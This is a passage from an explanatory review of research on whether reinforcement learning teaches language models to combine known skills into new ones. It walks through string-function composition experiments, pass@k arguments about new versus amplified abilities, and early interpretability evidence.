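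The success with combinations contrasts with results on *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark. After RL, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but mostly failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can simply include both modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

### Why they call it grokking

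Sun and colleagues use the word "grokking" because their model also improves abruptly after a long period without visible progress. But a network that groks fits its training set before it improves on test data, whereas this model fails both the training and test puzzles until the jump. The training puzzles repeat about every 15 steps, but the model never receives their answers. The curve therefore shows abrupt learning rather than grokking.

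### Combining known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether RL can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it or removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Reversing "tiger" and then removing its vowels gives "rgt". The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned each function separately and after that saw only the functions' names.

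For the second stage, the researchers split the functions into two groups. They trained the model on pairs of functions from one group and tested it on combinations from the other, so it could not succeed by remembering particular pairs. One control used RL on single functions only. The other used rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, which keeps the model's correct answers and trains it to predict them token by token.

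| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | Worse than RL on pairs |
| RL on pairs | 64% | About 30% | About 15% |

The first control shows that combining was a separate skill. That model got single functions right about 90% of the time, so it should have got about 81% of pairs right if combining them added no errors and the errors on each function were independent. The errors on three-function problems, which a language model classified, support the same conclusion. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the combination altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

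The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on string functions raised accuracy on three-number problems from 17% to 35% when the model had already learned the basic Countdown skills, but a model without those skills failed completely.

Deeper combinations are also longer, so these results may partly reflect an ability to handle longer problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated depth from length by examining the structure of Countdown solutions. Models trained with RL generalised to new structures as well as to more numbers. They learned expressions with two balanced halves before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with some nested shapes of the same depth.

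### When the combination never occurs

Later experiments have reproduced the gain in some settings and not in others. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports it outside the string task, using problems chained so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three in all four models, from 40% to 69% in the smallest (4 billion weights) and from 58% to 78% in the largest (30 billion).

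*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result on chains of algebra problems. RL improved performance on chains of three to five parts only if earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. Without those examples, RL did not help, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. RL then failed completely in two of the models but raised the accuracy of the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48%.

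Gemma may have differed because it rarely solved the training problems before RL. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so its overall success rate may have been as low as one in 20,000. When Qu gave the other two models 100 worked examples of combinations, their success rates rose to about 5%, and RL then raised them to 31% and 45%.

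Before RL, Yuan and colleagues' model could also solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts. Their experiment therefore shows that RL can extend occasional success with pairs of functions to longer combinations, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to combine functions without ever succeeding by chance.

### New ability or a likelier one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that current RL mainly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage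 points at k = 128.

For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average score is 2% at pass@1 and 99% at pass@256. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the averages become 45% at pass@1 and 50% at pass@256. The model is now far more useful when it gets a single attempt, even though it can no longer solve the second problem.

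Most of the original models' late successes were probably not lucky guesses, though some might have been. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the RL model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

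Yuan and colleagues reply that models have little left to learn from RL on such benchmarks, because the original models already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. In their own experiment, allowing more attempts closed the gap between the RL model and the original model for one and two functions but widened it for longer combinations. With five functions, the RL model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly 1,000.

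Even so, pass@k cannot clearly separate the two views. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new composite abilities by improving the separate steps, but whether those abilities look new in a sampling test depends on the length of the solution. Suppose RL raises the success rate of each step from 60% to 90%. For a ten-step solution, overall success rises from 0.6% to 35%. The original model would almost certainly have found the answer in 1,000 attempts, so RL seems to have amplified an existing ability. For a 20-step solution, overall success rises from 0.004% to 12%. The original model would have had only a 4% chance of finding the answer in 1,000 attempts, so the ability seems new.

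In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer to shorten strings by known rules, so they could check every step of its solutions. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" into "a" directly. The pretraining data contained only single-rule steps. A limit of 256 output tokens made the harder problems impossible to solve one rule at a time.

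On the 32 hardest problems, the pretrained model found no solution in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts by repeatedly using valid shortcuts. This is good evidence of a new procedure, though the token limit may have made the pretrained model look less able than it was. The change wasn't especially sudden, since shortcuts began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single-rule steps only around iteration 12,500.

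The experiment also suggests why rejection fine-tuning did worse, both here and in Yuan and colleagues' study. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and six failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy that successful answer, including the shortcut. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in a larger share of the failures (50%) than of the successes (25%).

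There is still little evidence from inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no detectable link to reasoning in the first few RL checkpoints but a clear one by the end. The paper concludes that RL built these features from scratch. But a feature can be present yet too weak to detect, or unused, like the hidden capabilities in the circle experiment. A stronger test would be to activate the 13 features in the model from before RL. If that model then solved problems it had failed in thousands of ordinary attempts, it probably learned during RL to use something it already had.
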